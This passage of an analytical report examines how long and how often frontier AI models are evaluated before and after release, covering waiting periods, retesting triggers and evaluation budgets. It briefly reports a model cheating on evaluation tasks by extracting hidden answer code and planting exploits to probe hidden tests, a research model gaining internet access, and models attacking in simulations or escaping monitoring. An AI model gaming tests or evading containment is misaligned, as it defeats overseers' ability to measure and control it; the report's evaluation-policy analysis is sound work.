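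A ten-week release cycle has room for a four-week evaluation window without overlap. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore give outside evaluators the time the Code suggests and still release five major models a year, if they were willing to release each one about four weeks later.

### Steps that money can't shorten

A thousand attempts can run on a thousand copies of a model, so together they take no longer than the longest attempt. But the steps within an attempt have to run in order, because the agent needs the result of one before it can take the next. At 60 tokens a second, a model takes about 23 hours to write 5 million tokens and almost ten days to write 50 million. Agents usually read many more tokens than they write, and reading is faster, so a budget of 50 million tokens rarely takes that long, but the agent also has to wait while its programs run. Faster chips would help, but even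 at twice the speed, writing 5 million tokens would take about half a day.

Tuning takes several rounds for the same reason. The evaluator runs the model, works out what went wrong, changes the prompt or the scaffold, and runs it again. Ten teams could try ten changes at once, but none could respond to a problem that won't appear until the next run.

Reading the records also takes time, and it can change the result. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its trial submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts, so the automatic grader's score alone would have meant little. OpenAI's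 communications and legal staff then had to approve METR's summary before publication.

Trials with people are the slowest tests. To find out whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work, for example, an evaluator has to compare beginners who use the model with others who don't. If the work takes a beginner three weeks, the trial takes at least three weeks, however many people take part.

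### A minimum window

The table adds up the time each step takes in an invented evaluation of 1,000 attempts, where the first results are bad enough that the developer has to strengthen its safeguards. Reading the records takes 167 hours, as in the starting plan. That is about five working days for five reviewers, or less than one day for fifty.

| Step | Days with 5 reviewers | Days with 50 reviewers |
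|---|---|---|
| Connect the model and repair broken tasks | 2 | 2 |
| Three rounds of tuning, each with a day to run and a day to read | 6 | 6 |
| Final run | 1 | 1 |
| Expert review of the records | 5 | 1 |
| Developer strengthens the safeguards | 5 | 5 |
| Second final run and review | 6 | 2 |
| Report and decision | 2 | 2 |
| **Total working days** | **27** | **19** |

Having ten times as many reviewers shortens the window by only 30%. The durations are guesses, and a real evaluation could easily take longer, but the Code's 20 business days look reasonable for an evaluation of this kind.

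A three-week trial with people would fit into the 27 days if it ran alongside the other tests. But if evaluators had to repeat it with the new safeguards, the second trial couldn't start until day 20, and the window would grow to 36 working days, or more than seven weeks.

Preparing early saves as much time as adding reviewers. If the evaluators can connect and tune their tests on an earlier version of the model, the first eight days of work happen before the window starts. The remaining work takes 19 days with five reviewers and 11 with fifty. But the final model may differ so much from the earlier version that the tuning no longer brings out its best performance.

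If the results are good, the developer can skip the new safeguards and the second run. A well-prepared team with fifty reviewers could then finish in four days: one to run the tests, one to read the records, and two to report and decide. Three to five working days may be enough to confirm that a model is fine, but they leave no time to add safeguards and test again if it isn't. A developer that has already announced a release date will be under pressure to dismiss a bad result or fix the problem later.

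Early access should therefore be one of the easiest ways to improve testing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to that of employees. Evaluators who work inside the company can assess both its training process and the finished models, and they could prepare their tests before the pre-release window opens.

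### Why developers shorten the window

Amodei acknowledges that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. If two companies have equally good models and one tests for four weeks longer, the other can win customers in the meantime. Each might prefer that both test longer, but neither wants to do so alone.

The delay can also cost far more than the tests. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $10 million a day. A window of 27 working days, or about 38 calendar days, would delay $380 million of revenue, while the starting plan cost only $210,000 to build and run. The developer would still earn much of that revenue later, unless a rival released an equally good model first. Users would also have to wait. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, argues that going without AI's benefits does serious harm.

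Developers also have a reason to use a model internally before outsiders have tested it, because a better model can speed up their research. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that people inside the company could misuse such a model, that the model could act against its developer's intentions, and that thieves could steal it even if nobody used it. Tests that finish just before public release come too late to address these dangers.

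Anthropic's internal models were well ahead of its public ones for much of 2026. Between late February and late September, they led by an average of about 5 points on a capability index, according to Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*. Brinton calculated this from a METR chart that dates each internal model by when most employees could use it. Delaying only the public release widens such gaps. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* objects to this practice and cites Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had kept from the public for four months, as a recent example.

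### Pauses

A pause doesn't necessarily give evaluators more time. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*. Because the pause covered evaluations too, OpenAI could use those 11 days to improve its containment but not to learn more about the models. The pause doesn't seem to have slowed releases much either. GPT-6.2 came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, six days longer than the previous gap between releases.

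Anthropic announced a longer delay on November 30, putting off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the decision. The company also moved more than 100 employees to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Amodei could extend the delay if safety and security haven't improved enough by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

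The six weeks give Anthropic's staff time to build better safeguards and tests, but nobody can test the new model during that time because it doesn't exist yet. Evaluators will need a separate testing period once Anthropic has trained it.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period is a required minimum time between the end of a model's training and a specified use of that model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes one as part of a possible law on leading AI models. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could extend the period substantially. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

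Anthropic is trying a shorter version on its own. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the period could grow over time.

Three weeks earlier, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, had proposed a waiting period mainly to allow time for testing. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, and could then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because more capable models can have problems that short tests don't reveal, such as those that appear only in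 long tasks or in large groups of agents.

The rule would apply to each version separately. If a developer filed one version on day 0 and a better one on day 5, it could use the first from day 10 and the second from day 15. It could keep training in the meantime. annawang decided against blocking further training, partly because a block would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for example to fight a model that was already causing damage.

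These proposals are meant to slow progress and to allow time for testing, and a rule can do one without the other. For example, a 60-day ban on using a model for research would slow progress even if nobody tested the model. Evaluators would benefit from a 20-day window with full access even if progress continued at the same speed.

The length of the testing period determines how much of the evaluation can be completed and whether a bad result can still change the decision. Fourteen calendar days include ten working days. In the worked example, evaluators who started from scratch with five reviewers would have finished only one day of their first review by then. Even a well-prepared team with fifty reviewers would need 11 working days if the developer had to fix something. Sixty calendar days include about 43 working days, which is enough for all the steps and a repeated trial with people.

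Anthropic's commitment is also narrower than annawang's rule. It covers only capabilities research, so employees could still use the model for other work during the 14 days. And it ends after a fixed time, whatever the tests have found. To turn it into a test window, Anthropic would have to give evaluators access from the first day and make research use depend on their results.

If the goal is to slow progress, the length of the wait matters more, and so does the definition of a new model. If the rule covers only models with much greater capabilities, a developer could make many small improvements and never trigger it. annawang proposes comparing each version with the last one that completed its wait, so that small improvements eventually add up to enough to trigger the rule.

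### Two estimates of the delay

Amodei wrote in September that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it provided "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities. Two groups have since estimated how much time the waiting periods would add. Lifland (2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Gould and Bostock (2026) give theirs in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence).

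| Milestone | Source | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | Lifland | about 2 weeks | about 2 months (60 to 90 days' wait) |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland | about 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days' wait) |
| Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. The figures for the longer wait assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. The 14-day figures assume that the wait stays in force throughout the rapid progress the group expects.

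The delays are short because research doesn't stop during the wait. As Gould and Bostock explain, it carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. For one generation of models, the time lost is roughly

delay = waiting period × (1 − old research speed/new research speed)

If the new model makes research 25% faster than the old one does, research with the old model runs at 0.8 times the new speed, and a 60-day wait delays research by 60 × (1 − 0.8) = 12 days. If the new model doubles the speed, the same wait delays research by 30 days. These delays add up over generations, so a 60-day wait before each release can cause a total delay of more than 60 days. About ten generations at 12 days each, or four at 30 days, would give a delay close to the 126 days that Gould and Bostock found.

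Postponing a single training run has a much smaller effect if other research continues. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though that is probably slightly too low. Amodei had called a six-week delay "very substantial", which may be true of its effect on the company's sales but not of its effect on when superintelligence arrives.

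The two estimates support each other less than they seem to, because both use the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. The forecast relies partly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times).

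*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a variant of the model in which AI improves more slowly at judging whether a better test score will bring real value. In this variant, AI can do nearly all white-collar work in February 2029, compared with June 2027 under the AI Futures Project's assumption about this skill. This 20-month difference is several times longer than any delay in the table. A waiting period's effect may vary less than the dates do, since it is the difference between two runs of the same model, but the exact figure of 126 days deserves little trust. The estimates still make it unlikely that a 60-day wait alone would cause a year's delay.

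### Objections to waiting periods

Some critics think the waits are far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude are left before Anthropic loses control, and that no progress happens during each wait. Even then, 14 days per generation would add up to a delay of only 84 days. Since research does continue during the waits, the real delay would be shorter, at about 17 days with the 25% speed-up from the example above.

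Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever others do. Amodei responds to calls for a stop by arguing that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far more than the United States' lead over China, so it would probably need an international agreement.

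Governments could also slow research more directly by limiting the share of computing power that developers spend on improving capabilities. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge such a cap to be about as good as a waiting period or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because the cap would slow research at once and the waiting period would have more effect in the long run. A cap would not give evaluators time to test each model, though, so they would still need a separate rule for that.

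Others would limit how developers can use a model internally before its release. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, wants a model to be public for at least 90 days before it can help build its successor. Brinton proposes that developers use only publicly released models for their own research. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, summarises the reasoning: public release is risky, but letting a model build its successor is riskier, so a developer that doesn't trust a model enough to release it shouldn't let it build its successor.

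Public use would help reveal rare failures, and outsiders could study the model before it influenced the next one. But public release carries different risks from internal research. A model that can break into well-protected systems might be too dangerous to release because criminals would misuse it, even if the developer's staff could safely use it under close monitoring. Under Patel's rule, the developer would have to release that model or do without it in research, and a developer in a hurry might release it. A public waiting period therefore has to come after a proper test window, because the public can't be the first to test a model that might help someone carry out an attack.

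## When does a new model need a full round of tests?

Giving every new model a full round of tests takes a lot of staff when a developer releases one every 12 days, as Google recently did. Many new models are small updates, and a full round on these may mostly repeat old results. Developers therefore use triggers, which are conditions that start a full round. The main triggers are a release, a set rise in training compute, a set rise in measured capability, and a calendar date.

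### The rules on retesting

The law leaves much of this to developers. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires evaluation with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but as El Filali and Bedar point out, the Act offers little guidance on what such an evaluation should involve. The detail is in the Code of Practice and in developers' own frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says these frameworks set out how and when a company will assess its models.

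| Rules | When a full assessment is due | Lighter treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 3, 2026) | Every three to six months, in a risk report on several models | Between reports, an account of how a significantly more capable release changes the analysis |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Before every release of a frontier model, for internal agents that substantially raise the frontier, and after major changes in how people can use a model | Incremental updates and distilled models (small models trained on a larger one's outputs) count only if their capabilities rise unexpectedly |
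| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | At the first outside release of a new frontier model | Later versions count only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better |
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Before a covered model goes on the market, with an updated report at least every six months for the most capable models | Cheap automated tests at points in between, and exemptions for "similarly safe or safer" models |

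Anthropic relies most on the calendar. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced risk reports, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps them. According to GovAI, outside review is compulsory only if the model passes a very high bar for capability and Anthropic itself judges that it has significantly redacted the report.

The EU Code has the most detailed exemption. A developer can treat a new model as similarly safe to one that has already had a full assessment if the new model creates no materially different risk scenarios, scores no higher on light benchmarks for the risk in question (apart from negligible differences), and has no known differences that would increase the risk. The developer then doesn't need outside evaluators.

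The word "known" is the weak point, because a developer that hasn't tested how a new model behaves won't know of any differences in its behaviour. Light benchmarks may miss these differences because they mostly measure capability. OpenAI's exception for unexpected increases has a similar problem, since someone has to test an update to find such an increase. Both exemptions therefore work only if every new version gets at least a light set of tests, including tests of propensity.

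### A rise in training compute

Developers used to rely much more on compute to decide when to test. Under its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic had to test its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute and also every three months. Effective compute counts both the operations used in training and the efficiency of the training methods, so a model trained with twice the operations and methods that are twice as efficient has four times the effective compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. OpenAI's 2023 framework used a twofold rise and Google's 2024 framework a sixfold one. All three companies have since dropped the fixed multiples.

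A compute trigger is convenient because a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, and can book evaluators in advance. The trigger can also apply partway through a run, although the tests are then far apart. If a run will use 16 times the effective compute of the last tested model, a fourfold trigger requires tests a quarter of the way through and at the end, so three quarters of the training happens between the two tests.

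The larger problem is that counts of operations now miss some of the most important models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes the recent growth in capabilities more to better algorithms than to additional compute.

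When Anthropic supported SB 53, California's law on frontier models, it called 10^26 operations a starting point for regulation. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 instead. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

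*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) passes on a clarification that these figures include reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards, so Anthropic hasn't lowered the count by leaving that stage out. But Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the post, observes that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26. A trigger at that level may still catch the strongest models while missing others near the frontier.

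Lowering the threshold helps only for a time. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in about two years. A threshold of 10^25 would then correspond to the same level of capability as a threshold of 10^26 does now.

Effective compute is meant to solve this by also counting better methods, but then someone has to measure how much better they are. One measure is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Kaplan notes that this loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The comparisons below come from Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). The scores are on an internal Anthropic index that combines many capability tests.

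| Older and newer model | Change in pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.6 Sonnet | Almost none | 130 to 133 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet | Almost none | 133 to 140 |
| GPT-4o and o3 | Almost none | 127 to 149 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Slightly worse or more | 137 to 149 |

For the last pair, the sources show that GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3, but not by how much. GPT-4.5 still scored 12 points lower. The index results also come from different test set-ups, so small gaps mean little. But those differences cannot easily explain the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3, and a trigger based on pretraining loss would not have required any new tests.

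A rule that required a full round of tests whenever a model's loss fell sharply would not have required one while models learned to reason, and would now require them constantly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved a great deal by GPT-6.2. Radar Digital reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in 2022 to 2025, without an equivalent acceleration in capabilities. Part of this pattern could be an artefact, since OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of text.

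### A rise in measured capability

A capability trigger avoids these problems because it applies however the developer achieved the gain. Suppose a rise of five points on Anthropic's index starts a full round. Claude 3.6 Sonnet, three points above 3.5 Sonnet, wouldn't need one, but 3.7 Sonnet would. As in annawang's waiting period, each new model should be compared with the last one that went through the full process, so that small gains add up.

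Five points is also close to the smallest difference such an index can measure. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4, which is wider than the five-point trigger. The difference between two models given the same tests may be more certain than either score, but a developer that wants to avoid a full round could easily find a defensible estimate just below five points.

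A point may not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no equivalent of degrees Celsius, where each step is the same size. A rise from 150 to 155 might bring far more dangerous abilities than a rise from 130 to 135. Anyone setting a trigger still has to choose a number, but Lewis's argument is a reason to choose a small one and to add separate triggers for dangerous skills. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also found in METR's tests of public models that the most capable models are becoming harder to measure.

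A capability trigger most clearly misses changes in behaviour. In AISI's simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attacked more often than not, while Mythos 5.1 hardly ever did. This looks like an improvement, but the next update could bring an equally large change for the worse without any change in capability.

### Releases and calendar dates

Testing at every release is the simplest rule, and it covers every model the public gets, including any the developer considered a minor update. It does not cover models that only the developer's staff use. It also does not cover changes to a model already public, such as a new tool or a better scaffold, unless the developer counts these as releases.

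Testing on a fixed schedule catches such changes as they slowly add up. Even a model whose weights stay the same can do more after six months, because people have found better ways to use it. A fixed schedule also makes it hard to dispute when a test is due. But at Google's recent pace, a developer could release about 15 models between tests six months apart.

The right testing interval depends on how fast models improve. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates the doubling to about October 2025. A developer that used to test every six months would now have to test every three to catch the same amount of change. Across METR's plausible range, the interval would be two to four and a half months.

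Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration of about 90% in April 2024. If both estimates hold, progress is now nearly four times as fast as when Anthropic chose a three-month interval in 2023, and the equivalent interval today would be about three and a half weeks. Anthropic has instead moved to three to six months. The comparison is rough, because one estimate covers a single company and the other covers the best model from any company. The evidence for the single-company estimate is also hard to check, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

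The triggers fail in different ways, so a developer can make up for most of their failures by combining them. It could run a small set of capability and propensity tests on every version before anyone uses it, and start a full round when the results change by more than a set amount, or after three months even if they don't. It would use compute mainly for planning, to warn evaluators that a large model is coming.

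### Retesting only what changed

Software engineers face the same question whenever they change a program, and they rarely rerun every test. They keep a record of which tests run which parts of the code. After a change, they rerun the tests that run the changed part, plus a random sample of the rest in case the record is wrong.

Suppose a program has 1,000 tests, and a programmer changes a function that 60 of them use. The programmer reruns those 60 and a random 94 of the other 940, which makes 154 tests instead of 1,000. If the change has unexpectedly broken 19 of the 940, the random sample has an 87% chance of including at least one of them. If it has broken only one, the chance is 10%.

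Evaluators can rerun only some of the tests when an AI agent changes, as long as the model's weights stay the same. If a developer gives an agent a web browser, evaluators can rerun the tests in which web access could matter, such as those for cyberattacks and for obeying instructions hidden in web pages, and a small sample of the rest.

When a model's weights change, nobody has a record of which tests the change could affect. Further training adjusts numbers that the model uses for every task, so training it to write better code may also change how it answers medical questions or when it refuses a request. In a footnote to its work on token budgets, AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, even though they score higher on average.

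Some of these declines may be due to chance, since AISI gave the range before its full analysis. If two equally good models each make five attempts at a task that they solve half the time, the second has a 38% chance of scoring lower than the first. Chance produces no declines on tasks that both models always solve or always fail. But even if only half of the reported declines are real, that is too many to ignore when using old results to justify skipping a test.

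The random sample helps less here than in software. If a new model has become worse at 20% of tasks, a sample of 20 tasks has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The evaluator then knows that something has changed, but not which of the unsampled tasks got worse. And if all 20 results are as good as before, up to 14% of the other tasks could still have got worse, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. For a grave hazard, the evaluator should rerun the tests after any change to the weights, and save money on tests for less serious hazards.

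Developers also carry over evidence less formally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues partly from experience with earlier models that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the new ones. This is reasonable as one argument among several, and Anthropic combines it with an alignment assessment of the new models. But the report also lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, in which case experience with smaller models would be a poor guide.

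### Testing during training

Some problems are easier to fix if evaluators find them before a model is finished. Under a plan on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, researchers would test the model during fine-tuning. If they saw signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. If the model kept failing in the same way, they would change their approach.

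Early tests can catch a dangerous tendency before staff start using the model, and they can show which training step caused it. But later training and better scaffolds may add abilities, so early tests can't establish what the finished model will be able to do.

Repeated rewinding also makes the tests less reliable. Suppose an audit misses a certain flaw 20% of the time, and every new attempt at training leaves the flaw in place. If the developer keeps retraining until a version passes, there is a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) that a flawed version passes within five attempts. A developer can guard against this by reserving some tests for the finished model and never using their results to decide when to rewind.

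### Testing after release

Some failures appear only in real use. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* uses this to argue for regulating earlier stages of development, but the point is also a reason to keep testing after release. Later tests can use attack methods and scaffolds that didn't exist when the model came out, and tasks based on how people use it.

Safeguards need frequent retesting more than anything else, because attackers keep looking for ways around them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company pays outsiders who find ways past its safeguards. In 2026 it also built an automated system to do the same work, aiming to match or exceed the outsiders' combined findings. It compared the system with its bounty programmes on biological weapons between April and September, and declared the goal met in October. If such systems work as well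 as this result suggests, a developer can retest its safeguards every week, not just when a trigger is met.

Critics object that testing after release comes too late, and this objection is strongest for open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw it after a bad result, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Defenders can still learn from later tests what to expect, but the developer has to decide whether to publish the weights based only on earlier tests. Those tests should therefore measure what users could do by training the model further and removing its safeguards.

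Models used internally raise a similar difficulty, because that use can begin long before any release. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) describes an unreleased Anthropic model, Model 2, that staff were already using heavily in August to write software and automate engineering work. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered it, but Anthropic's August risk report did. The report also describes a review before internal use. METR argues for forecasting a model's capabilities even earlier, before training begins, so that security is in place by the time there are weights to steal.

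The risk from an internal model can also grow while the model stays the same, because staff give it more work and check less of it. Kaplan's proposal accounts for this. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic wants to track what models can do, how well they can escape monitoring, and how much of the development of new systems AI does. Lorica likewise argues that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures. A change in either could trigger new tests. For example, if AI agents went from doing a quarter of a company's research to half, the company could repeat its sabotage tests even without a new model.

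Outsiders could see such a change if they had the ongoing access that Amodei has promised. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, they would monitor measures like these and could notice a significant change in training before the company decided whether to call the result a new model. To make full use of that early warning, they would also need the right to demand a full round of tests.

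## How would each approach spend the same budget, and how fast would that budget grow?

Suppose an evaluator has $300,000 and 14 days, or ten working days, to test one new model. The calculations make these assumptions:

- Tokens cost $5 per million, averaged over what the model reads and writes, and every attempt uses its full token budget.
- The tasks, graders and scaffolds already exist, and other funds pay the staff who run them.
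- Experts cost $100 an hour and take ten minutes to read an ordinary record.
- The evaluator has listed 20 test conditions with three values each, and wants to catch any failure that occurs in at least 10% of attempts.

### Three separate plans

| Approach | Calculation | Cost | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed suite | Nine agent benchmarks, eight runs | $36,000 | Dangerous abilities outside the suite, and what more tokens would add |
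| Deep attempts | 70 tasks × 5 attempts × 50 million tokens | $87,500 | Behaviour under other conditions, and rare successes |
| Direct tests of pairs | 1,710 pairs × 29 trials × 1 million tokens | $248,000 | Triples, unlisted conditions, rarer failures and longer attempts |

The three plans together would cost $371,500, which is more than the evaluator has.

The suite's price is about $36,000, one model's share of the $320,000 that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's benchmarks would cost for nine models. It is based on real bills rather than the assumed $5 per million tokens. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports about $40,000 for 2.5 billion tokens, or $16 per million. At $5 per million, the suite would cost only $11,000, but the higher figure is safer for a new leading model because costs vary so much. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga,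 2026) gives a median of about $800 for running one agent once on most of these benchmarks, but the most expensive runs on seven of them add up to about $7,600. Eight runs could therefore cost from $6,400 to $61,000.

With the whole $300,000, the evaluator could run the suite 67 times, but the later runs would add little information. Suppose a model always solves half of a benchmark's 50 tasks and always fails the rest. Its score of 50% estimates how it would do on similar tasks with a standard error of 7 percentage points, however often the evaluator repeats the same 50. Extra runs also don't fill gaps in the comparison with other models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses 29,923 attempts from this leaderboard by 54 models, only nine of which appear on every benchmark.

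The deep attempts resemble AISI's cyber tests. AISI found that about 8% of its tasks needed more than 10 million tokens, which would equal five or six of the 70 tasks here. Stopping at 10 million would cut the bill to $17,500, so the evaluator pays the other $70,000 mainly to find those few successes. Five attempts per task is still a small number, because a model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time has a 59% chance of failing all five.

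Testing pairs directly takes 49,590 attempts on a single task. This is wasteful because each attempt contains 190 pairs and the evaluator counts only one. With a covering array, the evaluator counts them all and needs only 1,856 attempts, which cost $9,280. For the price of the direct tests, the evaluator could run the array on 26 tasks.

A failure in the array doesn't show which of the 190 pairs caused it. To find out, the evaluator can change one condition at a time and see which changes stop the failure. Testing 20 changes with 29 attempts each costs $2,900 per failure, so the array is still much cheaper unless it finds dozens of failures.

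### A mixed plan

| Part | Share | Money | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression checks | 5% | $15,000 | Three runs of the fixed suite |
| Top risks | 40% | $120,000 | Covering arrays on ten tasks for the gravest hazards, and nine follow-ups of failures |
| Deep attempts | 30% | $90,000 | 350 attempts of up to 50 million tokens |
| Exploration | 15% | $45,000 | 1,000 agents in a shared environment with 5 million tokens each, and 4,000 shorter open-ended tests |
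| Expert review | 10% | $30,000 | 300 hours of reading |

These shares are a judgement. The allocation rule can divide the top-risk money among known hazards once each has its minimum number of trials, but it can't determine how much to spend on an unknown hazard.

The regression checks use the full suite because a shortened one is better at ranking agents than at detecting lost abilities. When Ndzomga tested shortened suites on unfamiliar scaffolds, the best selection methods still ranked about 90% of pairs of agents correctly, but the short suites explained only 65% of the variation in full scores, down from 90%. Ndzomga's recommended filter also removes the tasks that most agents pass, where a lost ability is easiest to see.

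Long attempts should go to tasks that let the agent use tools and check its work. McFadyen and colleagues found that ten short attempts began to outperform one long attempt at a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam. On the three benchmarks with tools, the short attempts needed a total of at least 5 million tokens to outperform the long one.

The $90,000 for deep attempts is probably far too high, because it assumes that every attempt uses all its tokens at full price. AISI's attempts with the same limit cost about $10 on average, not $250. At $10 each, the 350 attempts would cost $3,500, and the evaluator could raise the number of attempts per task from 5 to 29 for a total of $20,300.

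Reading the results would be harder than producing them. Kapoor and colleagues' software runs attempts on hundreds of machines at once, which cut their evaluation time from weeks to hours. But the plan produces more than 30,000 attempts, and in 300 hours the experts could read only 1,800 ordinary records. If they spent half an hour on each deep attempt, they would have time for only 750 ordinary ones. The evaluator should start the deep attempts on the first day, because they take longest, and run the top-risk tests alongside them. A bad result on the third day would then leave seven working days to trace the failure.

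### The next generation

The projection below keeps the token price at $5 and doubles the number of conditions every year. It multiplies the cost of deep attempts by 3.5 to 5.9 a year, assuming that token needs rise with the length of task that models can complete. Regression checks, exploration and expert review stay at today's cost.

| Item | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
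| Fixed suite, eight runs | $36,000 | $36,000 | $36,000 |
| Deep attempts | $87,500 | $306,000 to $516,000 | $1.1 million to $3.0 million |
| Direct tests of pairs, one task | $248,000 | $1.0 million | $4.1 million |
| Covering array, one task | $9,300 | $11,000 | $12,800 |
| Mixed plan | $300,000 | $560,000 to $770,000 | $1.4 million to $3.4 million |

Deep attempts would grow from 30% of the mixed plan to between 77% and 90% after two years. For a developer with a major release every ten weeks, they would cost 27% to 41% more with each release.

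The growth rate is uncertain, because leaving out a single model can move AISI's 4.7-month doubling time to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Over that range, the cost of deep attempts would grow 3.2-fold to 7.6-fold a year.

The suite stays cheap because its tasks stay the same, but evaluators learn less from it as models improve. If the typical success rate rises from 50% to 95%, each attempt gives about a fifth as much information about a model's ability. To compare models as precisely as before, evaluators would then need five times as many attempts on new tasks of the same kind. That would cost about $190,000.

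Replacing the suite costs more than running it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, RAND, 2026) reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. Seven of the leaderboard's nine benchmarks contain a total of 982 tasks. At $2,000 per task, the starting plan's figure, replacing those tasks every two years would cost about $1 million a year. An evaluator who tested ten models a year would spend nearly $100,000 per model on new tasks, which is more than they would spend on running the suite.

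### Changing the price and the number of conditions

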